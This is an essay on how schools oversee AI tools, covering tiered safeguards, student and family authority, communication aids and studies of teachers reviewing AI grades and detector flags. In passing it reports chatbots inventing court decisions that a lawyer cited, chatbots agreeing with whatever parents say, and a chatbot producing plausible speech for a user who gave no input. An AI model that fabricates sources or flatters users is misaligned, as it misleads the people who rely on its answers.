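Green proposes overseeing the institution instead of relying on individual reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. In a school district, the elected board could hold the hearing and the vote.

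To find out whether teachers' review protects against error, a district would have to test the teachers and the software together. For example, it might take 1,000 past placements whose outcomes it knows and find that teachers working alone get 200 wrong, the software alone gets 150 wrong, and teachers who see the software's recommendation get 180 wrong. The software helps the teachers, but their review makes its results worse, so the district couldn't present that review as protection against error. If the teachers and software together got only 110 wrong, the district would have evidence for having teachers review the recommendations. Testing only the software couldn't distinguish these two cases, because it would get 150 wrong in both.

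Such tests are hard to run because a district knows how students did in algebra if it let them take the class, but not how the students it kept out would have done. One solution is to admit every borderline student for a year and record the results. Small districts would probably need a state agency or university to run the test for them, and would have to repeat it after a major software update.

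Public approval has weaknesses too. Boston's district reached about 10,000 students, family members and staff through meetings and other outreach, and its school committee voted for the plan. Families revolted when they saw their own schools' new times. Placement software might likewise win approval at a hearing and then provoke a revolt if the board described the software's aims but never showed families which students would move to a lower class.

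### Uses that some would ban outright

Green also argues that governments should set "red lines" by banning some uses of algorithms, even if someone carefully reviews the results. Existing examples are the European Union's ban on AI that infers students' emotions and New York City's bar on AI grading.

The case for a ban is strongest when neither more accurate software nor a more careful principal would remove the objection. If a program could predict quite well which eleven-year-olds will get into fights, a school that watched those children more closely would be treating them as offenders before they had done anything. It would also catch them misbehaving more often, which would seem to confirm the predictions.

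Whether to ban AI grading is a harder question. Most people who object to AI grades worry that they are wrong, unexplained or bad for the relationship between teacher and student. A district could test for errors and reduce the other problems, for example by letting AI comment only on drafts. A total ban would also leave students with the faults of human grading, which comparisons of accuracy and bias may show to be serious. But a ban is easier to enforce than a rule requiring "meaningful" review, because the district doesn't have to find out how closely a teacher read each essay.

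### More review where mistakes cost more

The usual reply to both groups is that a tool needs little supervision when its mistakes are small and reversible, and much more when they can change a student's life. *A Hint is Not a Diploma*, a July 2026 essay from the US education organisation Getting Smart, sets out a three-tier version of this approach.

| Tier | Examples | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
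| Low consequence | Practice problems, hints, feedback on work in progress | Basic monitoring and an easy override |
| Moderate consequence | Placement recommendations, dropout dashboards, referrals for extra help | Documented uses, checks for bias between groups, notice to educators, human review |
| High consequence | Promotion to the next grade, graduation, identification for special education, accusations of misconduct | Evidence that the tool is valid for that decision, fairness audits, documented alternatives, human appeal |

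The proposal gives Diebold most of what she wants, because her after-school tutor falls in the lowest tier and can run without an adult. It also reflects part of Green's criticism, warning against "ceremonial" oversight and calling for meaningful review. For the top tier, it calls for evidence about the specific decision, since a test good enough for choosing hints may be useless for deciding who graduates.

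The essay falls short of Green's standard in the middle tier, where human review is the main protection for an individual student. It describes what a good reviewer needs but doesn't require a district to show that its reviewers catch errors. A school could give a counsellor training and an hour a week for the dropout dashboard and still not know whether her review improves anything.

The tier for course placement also depends on how a school uses the tool. The essay puts placement recommendations in the middle tier, but its author, a parent of two, would "fiercely object" if an opaque algorithm kept a child out of algebra. If a school's override records show that teachers accept nearly every recommendation, the school should apply the top tier's safeguards.

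### When small choices add up to a lower track

The tiers work less well when thousands of trivial choices add up to a serious consequence. Suppose an adaptive tutor divides a year of maths into small skills and gives a girl 20 problems a day for 150 days. She often mistypes answers she has worked out correctly, so the tutor underestimates her skill and gives her 12 problems on each topic when 8 would have been enough. In spring, the school lets students into algebra if they have completed 300 of these small skills. She has completed 250, so she doesn't get in, but at 8 problems each she would have completed 375.

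A student does 3,000 problems at 12 per skill, so she completes 250 skills and misses algebra. At 8 problems per skill, she would have completed 375. One extra problem on fractions takes a minute, and a teacher could have skipped it. No single choice to assign an extra problem did noticeable harm, and each belongs in the lowest tier.

A teacher reviews the placement, as the middle tier requires. She correctly sees that the girl has completed 250 skills and hasn't reached the later topics. The recommendation is reasonable on that evidence. The teacher could review it carefully and still approve it, because the mistake happened months earlier and has become a real gap in what the girl knows.

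The date of the review matters a lot. If someone corrects the tutor after 30 days, the girl has 50 skills and enough time to reach 350. After 90 days she can still reach exactly 300. After 120 days she can reach at most 275, so the correction comes too late. Each of the tutor's choices is reversible, but their combined effect becomes irreversible well before the school makes the placement decision.

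A district could fix this without asking teachers to approve 3,000 problems by assigning the tutor to a tier according to the most serious decision its results are used for. The tutor would then need the middle tier's checks for bias if its records counted towards algebra placement, but not if it were used only for homework. The EU's AI Act may go further and treat both uses as high-risk.

The school would also need a check early in the year that doesn't rely on the tutor's estimates. In the girl's case, a short test on paper in the sixth week would probably be enough, since she makes her mistakes on the keyboard. If she does well on skills that the tutor still has her practising, the teacher can move her ahead and ask whether other students have the same problem. The tutor could keep choosing every exercise in between.

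## The case for giving students and families the decision

The girl who missed algebra knew that many of her errors were typing slips, information that neither the tutor nor her teacher had. If she had been able to mark an answer as one, or dispute the estimate of her skill, she could have corrected the fault in the first week. The case for giving authority to the person affected rests on this kind of knowledge, on rights, and on what students need to learn.

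### Rights, responsibility and practice

Every UN member state except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Under Article 12, a child who can form views has the right to express them in all matters affecting the child, and adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The article does not give the child the right to decide, so a school could listen to a twelve-year-old's objection to an AI tutor, explain why it disagrees and keep the tutor. But asking only the child's teacher would not be enough.

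Parents base their claim on responsibility. They raise a child to adulthood and live with the results of a bad placement, while a teacher may have the child for one year. The US Supreme Court has recognised parents' right to direct their children's education since the 1920s, although this right has mostly protected their choice of school rather than given them control over teaching in public schools. Students and parents can also want opposite things. Students interviewed in Germany by Nagashima and colleagues worried about their learning data reaching their parents.

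The argument has a harsher history for people with disabilities, because doctors, relatives and institutions long made their decisions for them. "Nothing about us without us" became a slogan of the disability rights movement, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities lists the freedom to make one's own choices among its principles. People who need help with a decision still have that freedom. For example, a student with an intellectual disability might need an adult to explain two kinds of hint and let him try both before choosing between them.

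Students also learn to make decisions through practice. If a tutor picks every exercise and offers every hint unprompted, a student gets no practice at noticing that she is stuck or judging what to work on next. Only experiments can show whether choosing also improves her maths. The need for practice is a reason to give her many small decisions early, while mistakes do little harm, and larger ones as she gets older, but it doesn't justify letting her pick her own mathematics course at eleven.

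### What students and teachers in Germany wanted

Nagashima and colleagues individually interviewed 16 students aged 12 to 18 and 15 teachers, for 45 to 60 minutes each, to compare their views on control over classroom AI. The students and teachers had no known connection. Because most students and teachers in Germany had never used an AI tutor in class, the researchers drew eight storyboards, two for each of the four areas of control (content, help, data and working together). In each pair, one storyboard showed the student in full control and the other showed the AI.

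In one storyboard, the AI sorts a class into groups. Participants saw the first three scenes and said what they thought might happen next. The interviewers then showed them a good ending, in which a student works well with classmates he hadn't chosen, and a bad one, in which the student asks the teacher to change the groups and she can't. The researchers sorted the comments into 438 narrow themes and found 55 pairs in which a teacher theme matched or contradicted a student theme.

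| Topic | Students | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trusted their teachers more than AI | Feared that students would trust AI more than teachers |
| Data | Wanted to control who saw their data, but would share it with their own teachers | Wanted access to all students' data |
| Emotion and friendship | Thought AI couldn't see moods or friendships | Agreed, but also feared that some students wouldn't contribute and that the class would talk less |
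| Hints from the AI | Did not find them very useful | Thought they could be useful |
| Choosing one's own work | Wanted some choice, but expected some classmates to pick easy tasks | Thought choice was motivating, but had the same worry |

Both groups thought AI would sometimes misjudge what a student knew, and wanted people to be able to correct it. One 14-year-old described mistyping an answer and having the system move on to the next task about ten seconds later, which is how the girl's trouble with algebra began.

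The teachers underestimated how much students trusted them. One teacher thought students might suspect her of separating troublemakers when she formed groups, and would accept the same groups more readily from a computer. But the students said that teachers knew them better than any system could. Nagashima and colleagues warn that teachers who underestimate this trust may offer less help than students want.

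The disagreement about data was more practical. Students accepted that a teacher who couldn't see their work couldn't help them, but they wanted to know what the system shared, with whom and why. One teacher expected the weakest students to be the first to withhold their data. Another asked, "To what extent is teaching and learning a democratic process?" A third suggested that students might feel less pressure if they didn't know the system was alerting their teacher. That teacher's third-grade pupils were younger than any student in the study.

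The students wanted choices, with a teacher to guide them and act as gatekeeper for the AI, but they did not ask to decide everything. This arrangement depends on a student's relationship with the teacher. One 16-year-old said that disliking a current teacher was why the two hardly communicated. If students can object to an AI tool only through their teacher, those who get on badly with the teacher have the least protection.

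A sample of 16 is useful for finding out what views students hold, but it is too small to estimate precisely how common those views are. If a fifth of all students hold a view, a random sample of 16 has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. But if 9 of the 16 hold it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%. This sample also wasn't random, since the researchers recruited paid volunteers, and the participants were reacting to drawings of extreme cases.

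The researchers also discarded any student theme without a counterpart among the teachers' themes, so concerns unique to students may be missing. The results are probably not independent of those of Vincoli and colleagues, because the two studies share authors and used similar methods. A school could use the findings as a list of disagreements to look for among its own students and teachers.

### Age, knowledge and classmates

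The usual objection to letting students decide is that they are too young. Nagashima and colleagues cite research showing that adolescents are still developing the ability to set goals, monitor their own learning and see another person's point of view. A student given the choice may keep practising what he can already do, because quick correct answers earn him praise. One 12-year-old in the study predicted that many students would choose easy work to get more free time.

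Students' immaturity is a good reason to limit the harm a mistake can do, but a weaker reason to take away their choice. A tutor could offer three problems that all suit the student. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that it could also explain a recommendation and ask whether the student agrees, so that he has to think about his progress before he answers. They would keep primary responsibility with teachers and at first involve students in only one feature of the system.

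Unequal knowledge is a harder problem. A 13-year-old is unlikely to understand what level of certainty a tutor should require before it moves her on, and her parents may not either. The standard reply is that families can decide as patients do, who consent to operations they couldn't perform after the surgeon explains the options and risks. This works when a family can understand the consequences of a choice, such as whether the placement committee may see a tutor's records. A family can't set a cut-off on a risk score this way, because they can say how a mistake would harm them but not how often each cut-off would cause one.

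Parents with time, money and confidence are more likely to use any power they have to ask for, so giving families more authority can widen the gap between students unless the school helps other parents use it.

Peer pressure can distort students' choices. They may choose to work with friends who distract them, or avoid help they need. One student told the researchers that classmates would think "I am stupid" if they heard a request for help. Private controls address part of this problem, and both students and teachers thought that asking for help through the software could suit shy students. Some teachers found a virtual raised hand artificial, though teachers in North America had welcomed the idea in earlier research. The choice of a partner cannot be private, so teachers have more reason to keep some control over groups than over hints.

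### What is left when the whole class uses the tool

Authority consists of several smaller powers, and a shared tool weakens some of them much more than others. It does not weaken **notice**, because a school can inform thirty families as easily as one. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Students with Disabilities*, for example, advises schools to tell families when staff use AI to help write evaluations and IEPs. PEATC's *Artificial Intelligence in Special Education* (2026), from a Virginia centre for parents, suggests that families ask how the school checks AI-generated information for errors and say how they want staff to use AI for their child. But notice gives families information without any power if it comes after the tool is in use or if they have no way to object.

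**Opting out** puts students at the greatest disadvantage. Oklahoma's law bars academic penalties for students who opt out, while the federal government has declined to require parental consent. Suppose a class works on fractions with an AI tutor and one student opts out. His teacher can give him a worksheet, but he gets no instant hints, his answers don't appear on her dashboard, and everyone can see that he is the only one working on paper. If ten students opt out, she has to teach two lessons at once. Students have a real choice only if the school has prepared an alternative of similar quality.

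A school can obtain consent that turns out to be invalid. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined a municipality whose school had tested facial recognition to record attendance in one class. The school had obtained consent, but the authority found it invalid because of the imbalance of power between the school and its students.

**Letting students choose their own settings** works for settings that affect only one student, such as whether the AI reads problems aloud or waits longer before offering a hint. It doesn't work for shared settings. If Ana chooses Ben as her partner, she also decides for Ben, and a teacher who wants to explain a common mistake has to pause everyone. A class can still influence these settings together. Nagashima and colleagues propose letting students request changes through a dashboard, anonymously report AI actions that seem wrong or excessive, and take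 part in repeated discussions during the year. The teacher would keep the final say.

Students largely keep the power to see and correct their data, because each student has a separate record. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets parents inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct inaccurate or misleading ones. These rights pass to the student at 18. A family could use them to correct a wrongly recorded absence that had raised a risk score, but not to reopen a grade merely because it disagreed with the teacher's judgement.

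Withholding data is different, because it affects what the teacher knows about the class. Suppose 10 of 30 students are struggling with fractions. If 8 of those 10 hide their data, along with 2 of the other 20, the dashboard shows 2 of 20 students struggling. The teacher sees a rate of 10% when the true figure is 33%, and she moves on too soon. A better setting would let students hide their names but leave their answers in the class total. She would then know to teach fractions again, but not which students to help first.

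An appeal can be more useful when a whole class shares a tool. If one student shows that the AI tutor misread her typing slips, the school can check everyone else's records for the same fault. It should do this without waiting for more complaints, since many families will never make one. But an appeal needs a person who can change the result, and the teacher in the storyboard couldn't alter the groups. Where places are limited, as in an advanced class, a successful appeal may also take a place from another student.

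### Speed and authorship in communication devices

When a student can't speak, an AI tool may affect how they communicate, which is more personal than which exercise they do next. Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the methods people use when they can't rely on speech, from picture boards to devices that read typed text aloud. People usually speak at more than 150 words a minute, but some users of text-based devices manage about two, according to *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026). At that speed a ten-word answer takes five minutes, long enough for the class to move on.

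Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can suggest whole phrases or sentences from a few words. In *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), 12 people who use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) tried such suggestions while extending short replies, answering questions about their lives and asking for help. They expected the suggestions to save them time and effort, but thought it important that the phrases reflect their own style and preferences.

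Later work confirmed that the savings can be large. Venugopalan, Seaver and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, tested a system that expands heavily abbreviated text into full sentences. In simulations, it saved 57% more movements than an ordinary predictive keyboard. Two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, used it to type with their eyes 29% to 60% faster than with their usual methods.

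The user can reject the device's suggestions, but typing their own words takes time. Suppose a student wants to say, "I don't want to change schools because of my friends," and the device offers the first six words. Accepting them as a finished sentence takes a moment, while adding the last four takes two minutes at two words a minute. Frisch and colleagues note that users may accept longer suggestions as they tire. The resulting sentence may be fluent and nearly right but leave out the student's reason.

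Users differ in how they balance speed against control over their words, and the same user's preference can change during the day. *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'* (2025) reports that most users put control first. It cites an exception from *Why So Serious?* (2024), a study of humour in which users gave up some control to deliver a joke in time. A student might reasonably accept the device's wording for a joke at lunch but insist on her own when she is accused of cheating.

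In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2025) tried training a model on the user's own words, which seems an obvious solution. The lead author, who has used AAC full-time for over a decade, logged everything he said through his device for seven months, trained a model on the record and used its suggestions daily for three months.

The model picked up his multicultural way of speaking. But he had avoided swearing and some jokes while he knew the device was recording him, and he later removed remarks he didn't want a machine to repeat, so the model learned from a politer version of his speech. It also sometimes suggested intimate details in conversations where they didn't belong. This is one person's experience, and he reads well and types on a full keyboard. Students who type with their eyes or are still learning to read may have different problems. A school that logged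 their speech would also be recording what they said to their friends.

In *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper concern about children who are still learning language. A child may still be forming the opinion that her communication aid is meant to express. She may need time, and a partner who asks what she means and corrects misunderstandings. A ready-made sentence can end that exchange before she has worked out what she thinks.

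Griffiths and colleagues also compare some uses of language models with facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand over a keyboard. Blinded tests showed that the messages overwhelmingly came from the helper. The researchers had ChatGPT reply to a conversation partner with no input from any user, and it produced a plausible chat about rain and a pub quiz. In another trial, they gave it a short list of interests, and it replied as a football fan from Mansfield. If a teaching assistant wrote such a list for a student, the device could voice the assistant's assumptions as the student's opinions.

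The comparison fits best when the device answers by itself or the student can't check the text. It doesn't fit a user who reads the suggestions and chooses among them, though Frisch and colleagues warn that listeners may wrongly believe the AI is controlling such a user's message. When a statement has lasting consequences, such as whether the student wants to change schools, he could write it beforehand with suggestions switched off. A teacher can't check the AI's text for him, because only he knows what he meant to say.

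### Parents who use AI to deal with schools

US law gives parents a place on the IEP team, but many struggle to use it. In Connecticut, the notice explaining a family's rights is 41 pages long. David Bateman, a former special education mediator, told the news site CT Mirror that parents were putting such notices through ChatGPT and understanding them for the first time. Others use AI to explain jargon, prepare questions or draft goals, according to Stone's *Parents Are Bringing AI to the IEP Meeting. How Should Teachers Respond?* A former preschool teacher interviewed for the piece welcomed parents who used AI to turn school goals into goals for home. Bridgeport's chief of special education would prefer that parents talk to her district, but she conceded that AI helps those who feel intimidated and have no advocate or lawyer.

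AI can also give parents bad advice. CADRE, a federally funded centre on resolving disputes, warns in *A Parent's Guide to Using AI for Advocacy In Special Education* (2026) that chatbots get the law wrong and tend to agree with whatever the parent says. It recommends using them to prepare, but not to decide whether to file a complaint, because they can push parents towards formal action before anyone has tried a phone call. PEATC's *Using Artificial Intelligence as a Tool* (2026) adds that AI-written goals must never replace the team's own work on goals for the individual child.

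CADRE also tells parents not to paste an IEP into a chatbot, because the company may store the text and train future systems on it. But parents do this when they want the plan in plain language. A parent who instead describes the plan only in general terms protects her child's privacy but gets a less specific answer.

Schools complain about the length of parents' AI-written submissions, which can run to 20 or 30 pages. The head of an association of special education administrators told Stone that reading one could take most of a teacher's day. In England, *Complaints Handling In The AI Era* (2026), by the law firm VWV, describes AI-written complaints as repetitive, legalistic and often wrong about the law. VWV advises schools, so it sees these disputes from their side. Some educators want parents to disclose their use of AI, which is fairer if the school also discloses its own.

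The evidence that AI is increasing formal disputes is "more anecdotal than empirical", according to *What is AI's role in the special education dispute resolution process?* (Arundel, 2026). States received 10,610 written complaints about special education in 2024–25, up from 4,186 four years earlier (Bateman, 2026, *Special Education Disputes Are Increasing*). But the sharpest rise, 47%, came in 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT. Growth slowed to 32%, 22% and 7% over the next three years, while AI use was spreading.

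Given that pattern, AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the increase up to mid-2025, though it may have contributed. CADRE's director told CT Mirror that she was hearing of more complaints written by AI and expected filings to keep rising. Other explanations include the pandemic, better knowledge of the law, and cuts to the federal civil rights office that also handled complaints. States found a violation in 59% of the reports they issued in 2024–25, so many of the complaints have merit.

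Errors matter more as a dispute becomes more formal. CADRE warns that AI-written filings often lack required information and that the state may delay or dismiss them. In *Wilkes v. Canyons School*, a Utah case described in NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026), the parents of a boy with autism sued over several years of schooling. Their brief relied on court decisions that an AI tool had invented. The federal court rejected the part of their special education claim that went back more than two years, and ordered their lawyer to pay the district $7,000.

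## Whether educators catch the tools' mistakes

The Utah lawyer whose brief relied on invented court decisions was a human in the loop and could have looked the cases up before filing. A teacher who approves a grade proposed by an AI tool is in a similar position. Her review protects students only if she catches wrong grades often enough and seldom changes correct ones.

### How much review can gain

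Suppose a tool gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but she also wrongly overturns a share *w* of the outputs that were correct. After her review, the remaining mistakes are the errors she missed and the correct outputs she spoiled:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

For example, a teacher might review 200 grades proposed by a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, so 20 grades are wrong and 180 are right. If she catches half of the errors but also changes 5% of the right grades to wrong ones, she corrects 10 grades and spoils 9. That leaves 19 wrong grades, so her review lowers the error rate only from 10% to 9.5%.

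Review helps only if the errors she corrects, ec, outnumber the correct outputs she spoils, (1 − e)w. Dividing by e gives the break-even condition:

c > w(1 − e)/e

In the example, her review helps only if she catches more than 45% of the errors. The table shows the share she must catch with better and worse tools.

| Tool's error rate | Break-even if she overturns 1% of correct outputs | Break-even if she overturns 5% |
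|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | Impossible |
| 5% | 19% | 95% |
| 10% | 9% | 45% |
| 20% | 4% | 20% |
| 30% | 2% | 12% |

A more accurate tool is harder for a reviewer to improve on. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, only 4 of the 200 grades need correcting. A teacher who corrects all 4 but also overturns 5% of the correct grades adds about 10 new errors, which makes the results worse.

The formula's main weakness is that it counts every mistake equally. A teacher who keeps one student from a failing grade and changes nine others' grades by a single point has probably done more good than harm. The formula also treats each output as right or wrong, though two good teachers may give the same essay a B and a B+. But it shows which numbers a school needs before it can claim that review works. Green's objection to relying on a teacher's signature depends largely on how low *c* is.

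### Wrong grades planted in an experiment

The largest test with teachers, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), comes from Greece. The study showed each of 1,339 working teachers one student exercise from their own subject, with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a checklist marking each of the answer's five parts as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh. The others saw work with only one correct part, which deserved a 2, so the grade was too lenient. The study also varied at random whether the grade supposedly came from a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then entered their own grade.

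| Planted error | Fair grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When teachers saw a grade that was three points too low, they left about half of the error in place, and somewhat more when they thought an AI tool had made it. The researchers put the increase at 22% after adjusting for differences among the teachers, while the raw averages differ by about 14%. When the grade was too high, the AI label made no reliable difference, but teachers ended up further from the fair grade than in the harsh cases, under either label. The larger problem is therefore that teachers stayed close to whatever grade they saw first, and the AI label added a little to that.

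These averages do not determine *c*. An average distance of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers corrected the grade fully and the rest left it at 5, or that every teacher moved it halfway. The difference matters a great deal for a student near a pass mark.

The deference to harsh AI grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are uncertain. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all, but Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust had not made them more vigilant.

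The researchers think teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers asked teachers for their opinions of the grader only after the grading, and because teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations.

The experiment probably made errors easier to catch than they are in school, since few teachers get a checklist of which answers are right. But no real student's grade depended on the result, and a teacher might more carefully check the work of a student she knows.

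### When suggestions help the grader

A reviewer who relies on a tool does better, on average, if the tool is good. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), expert graders saw an AI model's scores and explanations while they scored essays. Their agreement with the reference scores rose from 0.71 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI alone reached 0.73, so the experts and the AI did better together than separately. Novice graders also improved.

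The most thorough trial of AI suggestions for feedback, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), involved 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory university economics course. The software assessed whether an essay met each item in a marking scheme and drafted a comment, which the teaching assistant could accept, edit or discard. Each student received AI-assisted comments on one assignment and comments written without AI on the other. Students revised their essays better after the AI-assisted comments, a gain equivalent to moving from the 50th to about the 70th percentile, according to the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*.

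The university also reports that the assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgements and changed the other 12%, which it treats as a sign that human oversight matters. But the share of outputs that reviewers change doesn't show whether they changed the right ones. In the formula, that share is ec + (1 − e)w, so reviewers with very different values of c and w can produce the same 12%.

| Tool's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Outputs changed | Final error rate |
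|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.5% | 12% | 12% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 12% | 16% |

The assistants in the first row are perfect, while those in the last row make the tool's results considerably worse. The trial is good evidence that suggestions improved on what the assistants wrote alone. It also had no group of students who received the AI's comments unreviewed, so it can't show how much the assistants improved on the AI.

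### Time pressure and explanations

The teachers in Greece had no time limit, so the closest evidence on time pressure comes from another profession. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

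The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the AI's estimates were substantially wrong for about half of the images, and some of these errors misled people. The researchers also counted how often the AI's advice moved an expert's judgement across the 25% threshold, which matters for later genetic testing. Of 560 judgements, 29 moved from the wrong side to the right one, and 38, or about 7%, moved from the right side to the wrong one.

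Time pressure didn't make those reversals more frequent, but it raised the experts' average error in them from 19 to 28 percentage points. In a statistical model covering all the images, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 in the final answer when experts had time and 0.48 when they had ten seconds. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Some of this should carry over to grading. A pass mark is also a threshold, so a tool could bring teachers closer to the right mark on average while causing more wrong passes and fails. A teacher with two hundred grades to check in an hour has 18 seconds for each, not much more than the pathologists had. But a short time limit may affect her more, because she has to read an essay before she can disagree with its grade, while estimating a percentage from an image is a quick visual judgement. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier work closer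 to schools, by Rastogi and colleagues, on predicting students' performance. There too, people with less time stayed closer to the AI's prediction, while those who knew more about the task moved further from it when they needed to.

The effect of explanations is less clear. The pathologists saw the reasons for every AI estimate and the teachers in Greece saw none, so neither experiment can isolate that effect. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* describes the main worry, that a fluent explanation makes advice more believable even when the reasoning behind it is weak. This is another reason to tie each point to a passage in the essay, where a teacher can check it.

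### AI grading in 33 classrooms

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 19 volunteer teachers in Washington State who tried an AI grading platform with their own classes (*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*). The teachers set 58 assessments in 33 classrooms and received 936 pieces of work. The software could draft a marking scheme, score the work and write comments. In the typical classroom, it scored 92% of what students handed in.

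Only 13 teachers answered the survey. More than 60% of them used an AI-written marking scheme, most after minor edits, and none reported a major rewrite. They were less satisfied with the comments. 57% found them clear and useful to somebody, 24% found them vague or unhelpful, and 18% (two or three teachers) called them incorrect or misleading.

The teachers trusted the scores least. One teacher had set an assessment out of 10 points, and the software marked some students out of 20. Another found that it deducted points for things that weren't in the marking scheme. *Automated Grading with AI?*, which tested two widely used grading tools on simulated student texts, similarly found considerably different grades for identical work. The tools also tended to reward copying a suggested phrase word for word more than a student's own equally good revision.

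A teacher can easily catch a total that is out of 20 instead of 10, but it is nearly impossible to notice that a tool would have given the same essay a B on one run and a C on another, because the teacher sees only one of the grades. Tian and colleagues found that teachers noticed some errors, but they did not report how many scores the teachers changed or how many they should have changed, so *c* and *w* can't be calculated from their study.

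The researchers didn't speak to students, so the students' views come from their teachers. Many students liked getting comments immediately instead of waiting two or three weeks, and some struggling students felt more confident after a private first reaction to their work. Others were overwhelmed by the amount of feedback. In one English class, students could see both the comments and the score, so they noticed that the comments were warm but the score was low, and asked their teacher whether the grade was accurate.

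One science teacher asked her students whether AI could grade all their work, and they all said no. "They want me to see their jokes and emotions," she said. She thought the software's feedback was better than her own. The students were happy to use the software to check their work before handing it in, which would leave the grading to her.

### Acting on a wrong flag

Teachers can at least check a proposed grade against the essay. When an AI detector flags the text as probably machine-written, they have much less to check the result against, because an essay seldom contains proof of who wrote it.

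*Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026) tested how an AI detector's report affects a teacher's judgement. In the study, 214 university teachers received the same Chinese-language course paper with one of four reports from an invented detector. Each report put the AI content at either 7% or 87%, and either highlighted four ordinary sentences in red or highlighted nothing.

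| Detector's report | Average score out of 100 | Likelihood of intervening, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, no highlighting | 73 | 3.4 |
| 7%, red highlighting | 72 | 3.7 |
| 87%, no highlighting | 61 | 4.9 |
| 87%, red highlighting | 52 | 5.7 |

Teachers graded the paper 21 points lower when it came with the most alarming report than when it came with the mildest. They also rated its logical structure lower. A teacher might reasonably give less credit for work she thinks the student didn't do, but the structure of an argument is the same whoever wrote it, so the report had changed how these teachers read the text.

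The red highlighting is especially troubling because it looks like evidence. The highlighting made little difference to the score when the detector reported 7%, but lowered it by another 9 points when the detector reported 87%. A teacher who rereads the marked sentences to check the accusation is likely to find that they sound mechanical, as ordinary student prose often does.

The experiment used extreme percentages and a single paper, and only 16 of the teachers had used a detector before. Every group also saw a report, so part of the gap could come from teachers feeling reassured by the 7% figure. Real effects may be smaller. Still, the teachers had the whole paper and were free to ignore the percentage.

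How often a flag is wrong depends on the detector, the writer and how many students use AI. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and a detector flags 80 of those 100. If it also flags 2% of the 900 human-written essays, that adds 18 false flags, so 18% of all flags are wrong. If it instead flags 10% of the human-written essays, which a vendor could advertise as "90% accurate on human writing", that adds 90 false flags, and more than half of all flags are wrong.

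The error rate can also differ between groups. Du and colleagues cite research in which some detectors misclassified the writing of non-native English speakers disproportionately often. A school with many students who are still learning English therefore can't rely on an average rate. Older rates may no longer be accurate either, because both the detectors and the chatbots keep changing.

A teacher can review a flag properly only with evidence that the detector didn't supply, such as earlier drafts, the document's editing history or a conversation in which the student explains the argument. In the experiment, a high percentage made three interventions more likely, including asking the student to explain the writing process. That is sensible if the teacher hasn't already lowered the grade and would believe a good answer. Otherwise, a student may be wrongly accused, as some teachers in CDT's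 survey described.

### What improves review

The most obvious remedy is to have teachers judge the work before they see the tool's output, so that it can't influence their first impression. The evidence for this has been disappointing so far. Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education* (2026), had 59 trainee teachers predict the final grades of 25 students each. Half saw the AI's prediction immediately, while the other half made their own first and could then revise it. Both groups were about equally accurate, but those who predicted first were less confident.

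The experiment had 59 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit from judging first. The trainees also had to forecast a grade from eight facts, such as absences and earlier marks, about a student they didn't know, so they had no special insight to add. Judging first may help more when the teacher has read an essay or knows the student. It also produces an independent grade to compare with the tool's, a use the experiment didn't test.

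Several designs for AI grading compare a person's score with the software's. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) proposes that a person grade as usual and that the software send questions where the two scores differ widely to another, perhaps more senior, grader. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025), which compared human and AI grades on 70 handwritten exams, suggests a similar role for AI, partly because teachers have biases too. These designs use the tool to check the teacher, so they save less time than having the teacher check the tool. They also miss any error that the teacher and the tool both make.

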